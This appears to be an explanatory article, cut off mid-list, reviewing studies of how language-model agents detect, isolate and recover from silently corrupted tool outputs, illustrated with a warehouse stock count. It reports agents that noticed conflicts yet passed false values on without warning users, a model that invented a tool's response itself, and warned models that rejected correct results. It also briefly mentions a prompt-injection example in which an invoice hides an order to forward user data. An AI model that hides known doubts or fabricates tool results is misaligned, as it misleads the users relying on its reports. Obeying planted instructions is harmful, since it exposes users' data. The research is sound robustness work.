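# How language model agents should detect and isolate corrupted tool and sensor outputs

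## What a corrupted tool output is and what an agent must do about it

A language model agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by calling tools and choosing each step based on what they return. The tools can be search engines, databases, calculators, other language models or physical sensors. Agents write software, book travel, manage stock and answer customers this way, and the quality of their work is limited by the information they get back. A tool can fail with an error message, or it can return a false value in the usual format, which gives the agent no notice that anything went wrong. Engineers who build aircraft and industrial plants have the same problem with sensors, and much of the vocabulary for dealing with it comes from their field, fault detection, isolation and recovery.

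### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, which Bolin calls the harness, combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends it to the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of calls. Because each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, a tool output stays in the model's input for the rest of the task, unless the harness condenses a long history to save space.

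Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark of agents on e-commerce tasks, write the same loop as three equations:

aₜ = A(q, hₜ, T),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here q is the user's query, T is the set of tools, and hₜ is the history at step t. The agent A picks an action aₜ, the environment E returns an output oₜ, and ⊕ appends the pair to the history. The formula has no term for whether oₜ is true, so a false output enters the history just as a true one does, and every later action depends on a history that contains it.

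Suppose an agent handles orders for a warehouse, and a customer wants 300 crates of a product. The agent queries the inventory API, the interface to the stock database, which returns 240, although the shelves hold about 420. The agent then acts reasonably on the count it received: it declines the order or buys crates that the warehouse does not need, and writes to the customer accordingly.

### Explicit and silent faults

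A tool failure is an explicit fault if it comes with an error message, and a silent fault if it produces a well-formed but wrong output with no message. Zhang and colleagues define a silent error more narrowly, as an output that is plausible, fits the tool's prescribed format and shows no sign of failure, but differs from the correct output in a way that matters to the task. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, distinguish the two kinds of fault by the status field that many tools attach to their outputs. The field reads "error" for an explicit fault and "ok" for a silent one, even though the value returned is corrupted, stale, empty or cut short.

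In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value.

Faults also differ in how long they last. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, combine the two distinctions in a benchmark where a transient fault affects only the first call to a tool and a permanent fault affects every call. For the warehouse, the four combinations could look like this:

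| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The API returns "Service Temporarily Unavailable", then works on the next call | The API returns "Data Source Retired" on every call |
| Silent | The API returns 240 from a server that missed an update, then 420 on the next call | The API returns 240 on every call, because its database no longer receives updates |

A retry is enough for a transient fault. A permanent one calls for another tool, or for stopping if there is none.

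Researchers disagree about which corruptions count as silent. Zhu and colleagues include only those that can be detected with common sense or basic logic alone, such as a count of −5 items. Zhang and colleagues class impossible and plainly out-of-range values as explicit failures, and call a corruption silent only if the substituted value looks reasonable in context. A count of −5 that arrives without an error message is still a silent fault, but it is easy to detect. A detection rate measured on such values is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would detect a wrong but believable count, such as 240.

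### Forms of corruption

A corrupted output is a tool output whose content is wrong, whatever the cause. The simplest form is a wrong value. Kraishan creates this by shifting a number by 20 to 60 percent or by replacing a field. The warehouse's 240 in place of 420, a drop of 43 percent, falls within that range. Zhang and colleagues need a finer classification because many of their values are words. A tool can return a neighbouring category instead of the right one, a category that is too broad or too narrow, or a similar phrase with a different business meaning. In one example, a user mainly watches videos of local football, and one video mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. The profile tool used to return "local sports". After an update that gives the word "blockchain" too much weight, it returns "blockchain", which is also a valid label.

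A stale value was once correct but is now out of date. Mazumder and Lia (2026) test for this in *AgentCheck*, a workbench for testing agents against injected faults. They ask for the current population of India and have the tool return the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion instead of the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. The response includes the year, so the agent can catch the error, but a stock count returned without a date would give it no such clue. Zhang and colleagues list staleness among their seven types of silent error but leave it out of their benchmark, because an agent can recognise an old value only with earlier or dated evidence, which their agents don't have. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists calls that succeed but return an outdated snapshot among the failures of agents in production.

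Outputs can also be incomplete. One of Kraishan's corruptions removes an element from a list. Zhu and colleagues include an output that gives a total of ten items but lists only two, and a completed booking without a confirmation number. An agent can detect both of these gaps from the rest of the output, but a shortened list with no total gives no sign that anything is missing. Mazumder and Lia require the agent to treat an empty result as missing information rather than as a finding that nothing exists. For example, an empty list of incoming deliveries may mean that no delivery is due or that the delivery system has lost its data.

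Some outputs are accurate but concern the wrong entity. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a request for the weather in Beijing that returns the weather in Tokyo. An agent can easily catch this error if the output names the city. Zhang and colleagues use a harder case, in which the output describes another real entity that closely resembles the intended one.

A deliberate falsehood can take any of these forms, but the person who plants it can pick a value likely to pass the checks they expect. Mazumder and Lia distinguish planted false claims from prompt injection, where a tool output contains a hidden instruction. In their example, an invoice contains a hidden order to forward the user's data to an outside address. This distinction matters because a filter that strips instructions out of tool outputs leaves a false number untouched.

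### Where errors come from and when they matter

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) traces a tool's output to the input of the call, the context and the tool itself, so the same wrong number can have different causes. In an input error, the agent gives the tool the wrong input. A calculator or code interpreter usually returns an error message if the input is malformed, but not if it is well-formed with the wrong content. In a context error, the information around the call is wrong or incomplete. For example, a household robot may plan its route to an object without knowing that the object is in a closed cupboard. A tool can also be wrong when the input and context are correct, as when an object detector labels a tomato as an apple and passes the label to the program that plans the robot's movements.

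Any of the three could explain the warehouse count of 240 crates. The agent may have entered the code for a similar product that does have 240 crates in stock. Its instructions may not mention that the API counts only one of the two halls. Or the database may be out of date. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the agent would see the same number in every case.

*AgentRobustBench* records a production failure in which the model continued past the marker where it should have stopped to wait for the tool, and wrote the tool's response itself. This failure does not fit the scheme above, because no tool produced the output.

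Not every error deserves a response. Sun and colleagues write o for the actual output, o⋆ for the correct one and d(o, o⋆) for the distance between them, and they set a tolerance ε such that

d(o, o⋆) > ε ⟹ s(ŷ | o) < s(ŷ | o⋆)

where ŷ is the agent's final answer and s measures how well it performs the task. Beyond the tolerance, in other words, the error makes the result worse. A robot that has to fetch a tomato fails if the detector takes the tomato for an apple, but a mislabelled loaf of bread does little harm. The tolerance thus belongs to the task as much as to the tool. An order for 200 crates goes out whether the stock is 240 or 420, while an order for 300 does not. For numbers, d can be a simple difference. Between "local sports" and "blockchain" there is no obvious distance, and the effect on the task is the only usable criterion.

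In Sun and colleagues' framework, the input, context and tool each have their own error tolerance. If all three errors stay within their limits, the output's error does too. Sun and colleagues also write that an accurate output requires all three to be right, but their formula doesn't include this condition. The formula is safer to rely on, because a wrong input can still produce an accurate output. For example, an agent that enters the wrong product code may still get the right crate count if both products have the same number of crates.

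To check how often the tolerance matters, Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of their 167 corrupted values would change the outcome of the e-commerce task. It found a change in 146 cases (87.4%). Corrupted numbers were the least likely to change the outcome, at 65.6%. For example, average watch times of 64 and 77 seconds both exceed a threshold of 60 seconds and lead to the same result. The overall share is probably higher than it would be for errors in general, because the benchmark uses only values that plausibly affect the outcome.

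### Detection, isolation, containment, recovery and stopping

Sun and colleagues derive three tasks from their framework. The agent must detect that an output is wrong by more than the tolerance, assign the fault to a tool and to one of the three origins, and choose a way to recover. Control engineers call the second task isolation, and its result largely determines which recovery can work. Correcting the query helps if the agent asked about the wrong product, but if the database is out of date, the agent needs a different source.

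Sun and colleagues suggest that explicit error signals can remove all three problems, which is somewhat generous. An error message shows that something failed and usually identifies the failed call, but if the data source no longer exists, the agent still has to find another.

The agent loop adds a fourth task, containment, which means keeping a wrong output, and anything the agent derived from it, out of later steps. This does not happen automatically. Bolin explains that Codex leaves earlier parts of the prompt unchanged where possible so that the model's provider can reuse earlier computation, and that it records a change of settings by adding a message at the end. In such a loop, a corrected stock count would appear below the false one, and both would remain in the prompt. Condensing the history may make matters worse if the summary keeps the false figure of 240 but drops the call that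 produced it. By then the agent may also have put the figure in a purchase order or an email.

Sometimes an agent should stop. Zhu and colleagues count it as a success when an agent halts on a task because a tool is permanently faulty and has no alternative. But if the agent's suspicion is mistaken, stopping delays the work needlessly, as when it refuses to use a count of 240 crates and the warehouse does hold 240.

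### A warehouse with three stock estimates

Suppose the warehouse has three ways to estimate its stock of the product. The inventory API returns 240 crates. A ledger shows an opening stock of 500 crates, 120 received and 200 shipped, which leaves 420. A scale under the shelf reads 8,360 kg, which is 418 crates at 20 kg each. An agent with access to all three can see that the ledger and the scale nearly agree and that the API is far from both.

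An agent that sees only the API has nothing to compare the 240 with. The number passes the common-sense checks that would catch a count of −5, because it is a positive whole number in the right field and an ordinary amount for a warehouse of this size. A model may know the rough population of India, and it can recompute a simple multiplication, but its training data does not cover what is on this shelf today. Repeating the call exposes the fault only if it is transient. If the database has stopped receiving updates, every call returns 240, whether or not there are 240 crates on the shelf.

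## How often agents accept wrong tool outputs

An agent that sees only the inventory API cannot tell that 240 crates is wrong. In most experiments with corrupted outputs, the agent can check the value by recalling the right answer, working it out or calling the tool again, but it still often uses the wrong value. Measured acceptance rates range from under 5% to over 90%, partly because some researchers count final answers that repeat the false content, others count trials in which the agent mentions a problem, and others count tasks that the agent completes despite the fault.

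### Final answers that repeat the false content

Sun and colleagues ran an early test in 2024 with a broken calculator. They generated 300 problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), the hardest with numbers up to 1,000, and gave them to five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5. Each model worked on the problems both alone and with a calculator result in the prompt. To break the calculator, the researchers replaced one digit of the correct result (changing 25 to 21), inserted or removed digits (25 to 205) or flipped the sign (25 to −25).

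With the broken calculator, accuracy fell up to 47% below the best level the models had reached without a calculator. The models tended to copy the false result and invent a justification for it. Accuracy dropped sharply for every kind of error, except that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 largely withstood flipped signs. Under the simplest prompt, GPT-3.5 solved 23% of the problems with the broken calculator, while Gemini 1.5 solved 84%.

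These models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same effect. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models with three tools. In the search task, the agent writes its own queries and receives up to five web results, which another language model has rewritten to support a false answer. In the summary task, the agent sends each document to a sub-agent (a second language model) and gets back a five-sentence summary without the source text. In the calculation task, the agent writes and runs code, and a script alters every number in the printed output.

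The main measure is the adoption rate, the share of runs in which the final answer repeats the corrupted content, counting only runs in which the agent received it. Adoption is sometimes reasonable, because an agent that does not know who the German chancellor is should use what the search returns. Yang and colleagues therefore report an override rate as well, which is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives the averages over the 14 models for plausible corruptions.

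| Tool | Task | Example of a plausible corruption | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 418 factual questions | A former German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, appears as the current one | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | Summaries of 45 papers and novels | A summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, a neural network built on attention, describes it as using convolution | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
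| Code executor | 300 calculations | The result is too large or too small by a factor of up to 2, in half the problems with the sign reversed | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rates are more worrying. The four GPT models solved 85.2% to 93.6% of the calculations unaided, yet repeated the corrupted result on 49.1% to 60.2% of the problems they could solve. The sub-agent adoption rate of 40.1% does not mean that the agents rejected the false claim in all the other cases. They may have left it out, since six of the models reproduced the correct claim only 68.1% of the time even when the summaries were correct.

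Models that resisted corrupted outputs from one tool did not necessarily resist them from another. Muse Glimmer-30B repeated only 4.9% of the corrupted calculations but 67.7% of the corrupted search answers. Even the lowest adoption rate in search, from Gemini 3.7 Flash, was 41.1%. Larger models generally adopted fewer corrupted outputs than smaller ones from the same family, though not with every tool.

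Yang and colleagues repeated the search test with four stronger models on 90 of the questions. Each model adopted about half of the false search answers, with adoption rates of 48.9% for Grok 4.6, 49.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 52.0% for GPT-5.4 and 59.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. The override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%. Each model answered each question only once, and the uncertainty is too large to rank the models (the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%).

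The effect also persisted in harder tasks. On questions that require several linked searches, three models had a mean adoption rate of 58.9% and an override rate of 47.3%. On arithmetic word problems, both rates were about 21% across seven models. Adoption (94.7%) and override (91.9%) were highest on multiple-choice questions about long documents, where the agent relied on a sub-agent's reading report. The override rate is less informative here because the models answered only 40.3% of the questions correctly without the report, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Some of the answers that the report displaced were probably lucky guesses.

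Errors from two tools can also combine. In 54 tasks, the agent had to find a literary fact, look up a number for it in a table and calculate with that number. Six models averaged over 98% accuracy when both tools worked. When both returned plausible errors, average accuracy fell to 26.2% if the fact came from a sub-agent and 19.8% if it came from web search.

### Problems that agents mention

Because an agent's final answer doesn't show whether it noticed a fault along the way, Kraishan measured noticing directly, in 1,920 trials on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. In this benchmark, a user makes several requests in a row, and tools act on simulated environments such as file systems, trading accounts and travel bookings. Each faulty trial contained one timeout, missing tool, renamed parameter or silently corrupted value, and later calls worked normally. A separate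 language model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, read the tool call, its result and the agent's next message, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. On 92 trials that Kraishan also coded by hand, the model's judgments matched the hand coding 85.9% of the time.

The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with explicit faults and 58.8% of trials with silent ones, but also in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded and nothing was wrong. Silent corruption itself therefore accounts for about 32 of the 58.8 percentage points. The false alarms matter a great deal if corruption is rare. If one output in 20 were silently corrupted and the agents reported problems at these rates, only about one report in ten would concern a corrupted output.

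The agents detected the three explicit faults at almost the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although each fault requires a different response. For example, an agent can retry after a timeout, but it has to change its plan if a tool is gone. The similar rates suggest that the agents responded to the error message and not to how serious the fault was.

Agents that missed a corrupted value did not always act differently. After a silent fault, 60.4% of trials ended with the environment in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. That is close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs, which can differ because the models' outputs are partly random. Kraishan explains that when an agent only reads a wrong value, the error affects its report to the user but not the environment. In the warehouse, a customer who only asks about the stock gets a wrong answer, but no one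 orders surplus crates.

Detecting a conflict is not enough to stop a model from accepting a corrupted output, either. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the calculation runs where these models gave the corrupted result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of cases, respectively, and contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%. The models seldom warned the user in these runs.

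Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before they act with siblings from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. The reasoning models mentioned problems less often, by 6.2 percentage points for Claude, 4.0 for DeepSeek and 16.6 for Qwen. They changed their next action after a fault more often, by 10.4 points on average, but were no more likely to end in the right state. However, the DeepSeek difference could be chance, the Claude difference disappears under another reasonable analysis, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

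Yang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. Thinking made both Qwen sizes they tested less likely to adopt plausible errors from each of the three tools. For the larger model, the adoption rate fell from 75.7% to 57.7% in search and from 37.9% to 19.2% in calculations. Both results can be true. Kraishan counts an agent as having missed a problem if it doesn't mention it, and a reasoning model may resolve a suspected error before it writes a message. The tasks also differ. More thinking can help a model redo a calculation or recall a fact, but it can't supply the balance of a simulated trading account.

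### Tasks completed despite a fault

A third way to measure the damage is to check whether the agent still completes its task. ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. The tasks range from a single chain of tools with no alternatives to networks with several branches. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of the four combinations of explicit or silent and transient or permanent faults, for a total of 2,000 cases. A run succeeds if the agent completes the task, or if it stops when a permanent fault leaves no other route.

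The table shows the share of successful runs for five of the nine models under the standard prompt, which does not mention that tools may fail.

| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 32.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
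| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 34.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0% | 42.3% | 18.8% | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The two columns for transient faults make the fairest comparison because they differ only in whether the first output comes with an error message. In both, a single retry is enough to get a correct output. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 68.0% of the tasks with the message and 12.0% without it, and the other models' completion rates dropped sharply too. The gap is smaller for permanent faults, mainly because the agents already did badly when the tool returned an explicit error.

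These numbers are low even though Zhu and colleagues designed their silent errors to be obvious, such as a negative stock count. One reason is that an agent must respond to an error as well as notice it. If it spots the negative count but carries on with the next tool, it fails. The agent is also instructed not to replace a tool result with its own knowledge. This rule makes sense in a test of tool use, but an agent may read it as a reason to keep whatever the tool returned. An agent with a 6% success rate may therefore have believed fewer than 94% of the corrupted outputs.

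Larger models are only slightly better at recovering from faults. Zhu and colleagues estimate from six models with published weights that a tenfold increase in size raises success on fault-free tasks by 17.85 percentage points, but the rate of recovery from faults by only 4.88 points. The estimate is based on few models, which come from different families and differ in more than size.

Agents also struggled on ToolBench-X, a benchmark with a different mix of faults. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,106 tasks. The agent could overcome the faults in every task, but the best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3%. GPT-5.4 solved 72.7% of the tasks in which a correct value arrived in an unexpected format, but only 35.0% of those in which it had to reconcile incomplete or contradictory sources. Agents did better on the workbench that serves the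 outdated census figure, where the best of five agents passed 105 of 120 fault scenarios and the weakest passed 77. When they failed, they usually used a wrong output confidently rather than crashing.

### How subtle the error is

How often agents accept wrong outputs depends as much on the kind of corruption as on the choice of model. Yang and colleagues reversed the sign of the result in half of their calculation problems. Agents repeated 14.7% of the corrupted results that had the wrong sign and 56.3% of those that had the right sign. The size of the error mattered less. Across errors by factors of about 2 to 100, the mean adoption rate fell only from 35.5% to 24.5%.

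In search, agents adopted an answer that belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, in 12.6% of cases. They accepted an invented name or an absurd number in 36.9% of cases, and a real but wrong answer in 68.0%. A model that knows German politics should find the invented name "Teslan Fengrave" at least as strange as the name of a former chancellor, but an invented name still fits the form of the answer, unlike "11".

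Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with wrong calculator results. Models rejected a result more often when more of its characters differed from the correct one, while the numerical distance mattered little. For example, changing 123 to 119 alters two characters and moves the value by 4, while changing it to −123 adds one character and moves the value by 246. There were exceptions to this pattern, as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 detected flipped signs most easily. GPT-3.5 and Command-R were best at detecting results with too many or too few digits, and Command-R+ at detecting a wrong last digit. All five models rejected far fewer errors when the correct answer was above a million.

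By these standards, the warehouse error is hard to detect because the false count of 240 has the same sign and number of digits as the true count of about 420.

### What the model already knows

Agents accept fewer wrong outputs when the material is familiar. In the calculation task, they repeated 13.0% of the corrupted sums but 57.1% of the corrupted logarithms, which are much harder to check by reasoning alone. In search, the adoption rate was 59.7% for facts that never change and 76.6% for facts that change quickly. For summaries, it was 24.0% for well-known papers that were probably in the models' training data and 55.4% for papers published after the training data ended.

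Models often accept false search results even when they know the correct answer. Even on facts that never change, they abandoned a correct answer in 53.9% of cases. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the corrupted results.

A model also doesn't always need to know the right answer to doubt a wrong one. Sun and colleagues found that models caught errors most easily on problems they could solve, but GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Command-R+ also rejected most of the wrong results on problems they had failed to solve. The smaller models accepted more of these errors. One can tell that 120 × 131 doesn't end in a 7 without working out the product, but there is no such shortcut for the crate count.

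### Judging an output and using it

Agents do better when someone asks them whether an output is correct. Sun and colleagues ran a second test in which the model only had to accept or reject a calculator result. Half of the 600 results were correct, so guessing would score 50%. With no warning about errors, GPT-3.5 judged 79% of the results correctly, and GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 each judged 92% correctly. The models often recognised a result as wrong but failed to give the right answer when they had to solve the problem with the broken calculator, even when they could solve it without the calculator.

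An agent in the middle of a task is rarely asked such a question. It has to question the value it has just received without being prompted, while keeping track of a plan whose next step usually needs that value. Kraishan suggests this difference is one reason a general instruction to check results may become less effective during a longer task.

How often models accept a corrupted value can depend on how it reaches them. Yang and colleagues tested six models on the same kind of corrupted calculation. The models repeated the wrong number in 40.2% of runs when the code executor returned it, 3.8% when it appeared under a heading for background information, and 1.8% when the user stated it in the prompt. The override rate fell from 39.4% with the code executor as the source to 0.2% with the user.

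The executor results are not enough to conclude that models trust tools more than people. Yang and colleagues point out that the conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool and in how the exchange unfolded. With the executor, the prompt told the agent to use the tool, and the false number came from code the agent had just written. When the number was in the prompt, the model could simply do the calculation itself. Results for the other two tools do not show a general preference for tools either. In search, models adopted the false answer 75.4% of the time when the tool returned it and 77.4% when the user supplied it. For summaries, the rates were 39.0% and 36.7%.

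The result still matters for testing agents. If a developer pastes false calculation results into a prompt and the model corrects nearly all of them, the developer learns very little about what the agent will do when its own code executor returns the same false results.

### Ignoring a correct output

An agent can also discard a correct output because it looks wrong. Suppose the agent expects about 420 crates based on the previous day's count, but the API correctly returns 240 because a large order left the warehouse this morning. If the agent relies on its expectation, it promises crates that are no longer there.

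*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) uses 750 questions from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate to test whether models ignore tool results. For each question, the tool returns a value that contradicts the one a model is likely to remember, and the model should use the returned value. The median model, out of 19, called the tool but failed to use its result on 2.8% of the questions. Only Llama-3.1-70B (11.2%) and Llama-3.1-8B (30.4%) exceeded 6%. Failing to call the tool at all was generally much more common, occurring on 11.8% to 28.5% of the questions.

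Agents sometimes reject correct outputs. When Sun and colleagues asked models to reason step by step before accepting or rejecting a calculator result, most of the mistakes were rejections of correct results. The models had copied the equation wrongly into their reasoning, so their answer didn't match the calculator's. But when Yang and colleagues gave six models working tools, the models answered 94.2% of the search questions and 99.8% of the calculations correctly.

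Three models appear in both sets of tests. GPT-5.4 mini ignored the tool's result on 5.5% of Soni's questions and adopted 72.0% of the plausible false answers in the search test by Yang and colleagues. The figures are 4.3% and 61.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 2.7% and 66.0% for Gemma-4-31B. The tasks differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but undue trust is by far the more common error for all three models.

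The two tests also reward opposite behaviour. In both, a tool's output conflicts with what the model probably remembers. Soni counts the model as correct if it gives up its own answer, while Yang and colleagues count the same step as adopting a false one. An agent that always repeated its tools would never ignore a result in the first test but would adopt every corruption in the second, and an agent that always trusted its memory would do the reverse. To do well on both, an agent needs some evidence beyond the conflict itself about which side is wrong.

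## Whether instructions and training make agents more careful

The easiest way to make an agent more careful about its tools is to add a warning to its prompt. Labeling each tool output takes more work, because someone has to judge how reliable the output is. Training requires examples and access to the model's weights, and editing the model's internal activations requires that access every time the agent runs. Researchers have tried all of these methods against silent faults. Some prompts produced the largest gains, while others had no effect.

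### Warnings in the prompt

In 2024, Sun and colleagues added a disclaimer to the prompt for their broken calculator, warning that the tool could sometimes give incorrect answers and asking the model to verify the output. The disclaimer raised the share of problems solved from 23% to 53% for GPT-3.5 and from 57% to 76% for Command-R+. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were already misled less often, gained 6 points each, and Command-R did not improve. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5 from 46% to 81%, still below the 85% it had reached without a calculator. A checklist did no better overall, although it asked about the sign, magnitude and digits, which were the features the researchers had corrupted.

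The warnings made the smaller models overcautious. When GPT-3.5 and Command-R only had to accept or reject a result, most of their errors without a warning were false acceptances. With a warning, they leaned heavily towards rejecting results, including many correct ones.

Kraishan tested a similar instruction on Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended thinking, asking the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. Over 480 trials, the share of faults that the agent treated as a problem rose by 0.6 percentage points without thinking and 2.5 points with it, and both increases could be due to chance. Detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The standard prompt already told the agent to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so both groups had some hint that tools might misbehave.

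Zhu and colleagues wrote a longer failure-aware prompt. They warn the agent that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and ask it to consider whether the fields are present, the values reasonable and the types right for the next step. They add that other combinations of tools may do the same job, and tell the agent to stop and report the failed step if nothing works. The table shows how the share of successful runs changed for five of the nine models.

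| Model | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent | Explicit, transient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% → 43.3% | 9.0% → 34.0% | 59.8% → 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.8% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 25.3% | 49.0% → 75.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.0% → 14.8% | 8.5% → 17.0% | 60.0% → 66.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.3% → 9.5% | 2.3% → 6.0% | 42.3% → 48.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9.5% → 9.3% | 7.3% → 9.0% | 36.5% → 44.3% |

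Some of this improvement probably comes from agents responding better to errors rather than noticing more of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 26.5 points on explicit transient faults, where an error message already showed the failure, so the prompt must have helped mainly with what to do next. On silent faults, too, some agents may have already doubted the value but retried or stopped only once the prompt clearly permitted it.

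Zhu and colleagues used the failure-aware prompt only in runs with a fault, so they did not measure its effect when every tool works. Most outputs in the faulty runs were still correct, so frequent false alarms would have lowered the success rate, but an occasional needless retry would not have.

Yang and colleagues compared three one-paragraph instructions on six models. The table shows the percentage-point change in the adoption rate on questions where the agent received the corrupted content both with and without the instruction.

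| Instruction | What the agent should do | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | Compare the central claim with what it already knows and with the task | −5.3 | −9.8 | −9.0 |
| Verify | Make a different follow-up call if the output conflicts with what it knows | −4.0 | −4.0 | −9.8 |
| Disclose | State the competing claims and the basis for its choice | −2.9 | −1.0 | −1.6 |

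These are small reductions from average rates of 75.4% in search, 39.0% for summaries and 40.2% for calculations. The effects also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. In calculations, the Compare instruction lowered adoption by 25.1 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 7.1 for GPT-5.4 nano, while Verify lowered it by 7.4 points for mini and 29.1 for nano.

When the tools worked, Verify had almost no effect on accuracy, but Compare lowered accuracy in search from 94.2% to 90.9%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that Compare may lead agents to question reliable information. Nearly all of the drop came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the other five models each moved by less than a percentage point. For summaries, more of the models lost accuracy.

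The search and summary tests put Verify at a disadvantage. Each further search returned results rewritten to support the same false answer, and a second call to the sub-agent about the same document returned the same summary. The small gains in these tests are weak evidence of how much a second call helps when it reaches an independent source.

### Why the prompts gave such different results

One explanation is that a warning helps only if the error is easy to spot. Agents given the failure-aware prompt were told to look for missing fields and unreasonable values, which were much of what was wrong with Zhu and colleagues' deliberately obvious errors. Kraishan's corrupted values were plausible, and an agent reading a simulated account balance for the first time has little idea what the balance should be.

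Yang and colleagues provide a better test, because they used the same prompts and models on easier and harder material. The Compare prompt reduced the adoption of false claims about famous novels from 33.0% to 11.4%, but only from 58.2% to 54.1% for papers published after the models' training data ended. The Verify prompt reduced the adoption of corrupted sums from 21.6% to 8.0%, but of corrupted powers only from 44.7% to 41.3%. In these cases, the prompts helped most where the model could check the material. But even for the novels, Compare lowered the accuracy of the summaries from 60.0% to 49.5% when the sub-agent's reports were correct.

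Results on natural errors fit the same explanation. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to accept or reject the outputs of two tools in a simulated household robot, an object detector and a planner that chooses the next movement. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 with F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The general disclaimer changed scores by −2 to +6 points. A checklist of the planner's usual failures, such as trying to grasp an object that is too far away, raised Gemini 1.5's score from 49 to 63 when it answered without step-by-step reasoning.

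But MiniMax-M2.7 barely improved on silent faults, even though it received the same prompt and the same obvious errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. In contrast, GPT-OSS-20B adopted plausible search answers 11 to 14 points less often under each of the three instructions that Yang and colleagues tried. How easily an error can be checked cannot explain these differences between models.

The calculator results only weakly support Kraishan's explanation that agents judge a single output more easily than they notice a problem mid-task. The disclaimer improved GPT-3.5's score by 7 points when the model judged results and by 30 points when it had to solve the problem, which is harder. Large effects can also occur in long tasks, since those of Zhu and colleagues take at least five tool calls. A general instruction may still become less effective over a long task, but none of these experiments varies task length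 while keeping the model, prompt and error the same.

### Reliability labels

A tool provider can label an output to indicate how far the agent should trust it. Yang and colleagues added a label to every corrupted search result and told six models to take it into account. The label "Low" reduced the adoption rate by 4.0 percentage points, while "High" raised it by 0.7 points, which could be chance. A numerical score of 0.10 reduced adoption by 2.5 points and a score of 0.95 reduced it by 0.4, but neither effect is statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. Naming Wikipedia as the source changed adoption by 1.7 points, and naming X changed it by 3.0. When the prompt did not mention the labels, none had a reliable effect.

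Even when every result had a reliability score of 0.10, the agents repeated the false answer in 71.5% of cases. This is partly understandable, since they had no higher-rated result to use instead.

A confidence score did not help much either. Sun and colleagues gave the calculator a score based on how closely its false result resembled the correct one. No real tool could supply this score, because computing it requires the correct answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, the score added nothing on average to the plain disclaimer, and without step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 1.5 did worse with the score (76%) than with no warning (84%).

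Labels also depend on someone noticing the problem. The provider of the stock API could mark the count of 240 as unreliable only after discovering that the database had stopped receiving updates.

### Training agents to resist false answers

Yang and colleagues trained three models with published weights on search questions and tested them on the 418 questions from their main search test. They compared four methods:

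- Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example runs, here 194 successful runs with correct search results.
- A second version adds 64 runs in which the agent resisted a false result.
- Direct preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same false result, 327 in all, and teaches the model to prefer the one that resists it.
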